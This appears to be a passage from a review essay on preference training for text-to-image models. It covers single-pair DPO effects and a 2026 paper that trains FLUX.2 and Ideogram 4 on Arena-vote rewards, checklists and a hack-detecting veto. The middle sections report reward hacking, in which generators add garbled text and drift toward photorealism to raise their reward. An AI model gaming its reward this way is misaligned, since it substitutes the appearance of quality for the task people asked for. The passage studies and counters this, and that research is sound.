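Kim and colleagues also ran a small experiment on how training on one pair affects other answers. For each of 64 prompts, they gave the model one DPO step on a single pair. The chosen answer and a lightly reworded version of it became likelier, while an unrelated answer hardly changed. When they combined all 64 pairs in one step, many of the chosen answers became less likely. Some of this spreading lets a model apply a correction to new prompts, but with edited pairs the increase can also spread to the rejected answer.

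### Training on several rewards with a veto

Image training has changed since RPO. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to two current generators, FLUX.2 dev and Ideogram 4. The main reward comes from a model fitted to about 5 million human votes from Arena, a website where people compare images without knowing which generator made them. The paper adds two written checklists for each prompt, one for whether the image includes everything requested and one for whether it contains anything unrequested. The second applies only when the prompt calls for strict adherence, because other prompts leave room for additions, such as a few flowers beside an Impressionist country road.

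After a first round of training, they examined 205 failures and found two common forms of reward hacking. The generator added garbled text, and it drifted toward photorealism even when the prompt asked for, say, a storybook illustration. A vision-language model then checked for both during a new training run, comparing each image with the untrained generator's version to detect the drift in style. If it found either problem, it vetoed the preference reward:

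$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

Here $z$ is the preference reward relative to the average, and $v$ is 1 if the image has a detected hack and 0 otherwise. An image with garbled text and a reward of +1.5 gets 0, while one with a reward of −0.8 stays at −0.8. The policy gets no bonus for avoiding a hack, so it can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detector. Adding the detector's output as another reward instead lowered the win rate over untrained FLUX.2 from 63.5% to 52.6%.

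The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 preferred the trained FLUX.2 to the untrained one. Except in the first row, the preference reward is the model fitted to Arena votes:

| Rewards used in training | Gemini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore, HPSv2 and other public scorers | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Preference reward only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Preference reward and checklist of requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% |
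| The same, plus checklist of unrequested additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, plus the veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the weights with and without the veto | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The first row weakens RPO's evidence. The training rewards in that row included PickScore and HPSv2, which Zhao and colleagues use to measure success, and both judges rated a strong modern generator's images worse after the training. RPO may not have had the same effect, because reinforcement learning optimizes a scorer much more strongly than RPO does. But a higher PickScore or HPSv2 score clearly isn't enough to show that a picture is better.

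Using several rewards isn't enough by itself, since the first recipe also did that. The checklists helped because they covered things the preference reward missed. The veto's own effect is harder to see because it left the overall win rate about the same but changed which prompts the model did well on. Averaging the two sets of weights combined some of their strengths.

Gemini isn't an independent judge, because versions of it wrote the checklists, and Gemini 3.5 Flash expanded the test prompts and helped pick the best checkpoint. This could explain why Gemini scored the final model higher than GPT-5.4 did. When PickScore replaced the Arena reward model, though, the two judges gave nearly the same result, at 62.6% and 62.3%.

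The best evidence that the gains hold comes from human votes. On Arena's public leaderboard, the final FLUX.2 model scored 1202, compared with 1133 for the untrained one. A 69-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons, between the two AI judges' estimates. Ideogram 4's lead was 19.5 points, or about 53% of comparisons, and the margins of error make that improvement much less certain. Ban and colleagues trained each model only once. Arena votes also supplied the preference reward, so people on another site might favor the trained models less, but the leaderboard votes did come from real people judging new images.

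Like critiques, these checklists state in words what an image should contain. The answers go straight into the reward instead of passing through an editor that might spoil the picture. Unlike a checklist, an edited pair includes an example of the corrected image. It is unknown whether that example would still help a generator as good as FLUX.2, because Ban and colleagues didn't train on edited pairs and Zhao and colleagues trained a weaker generator.
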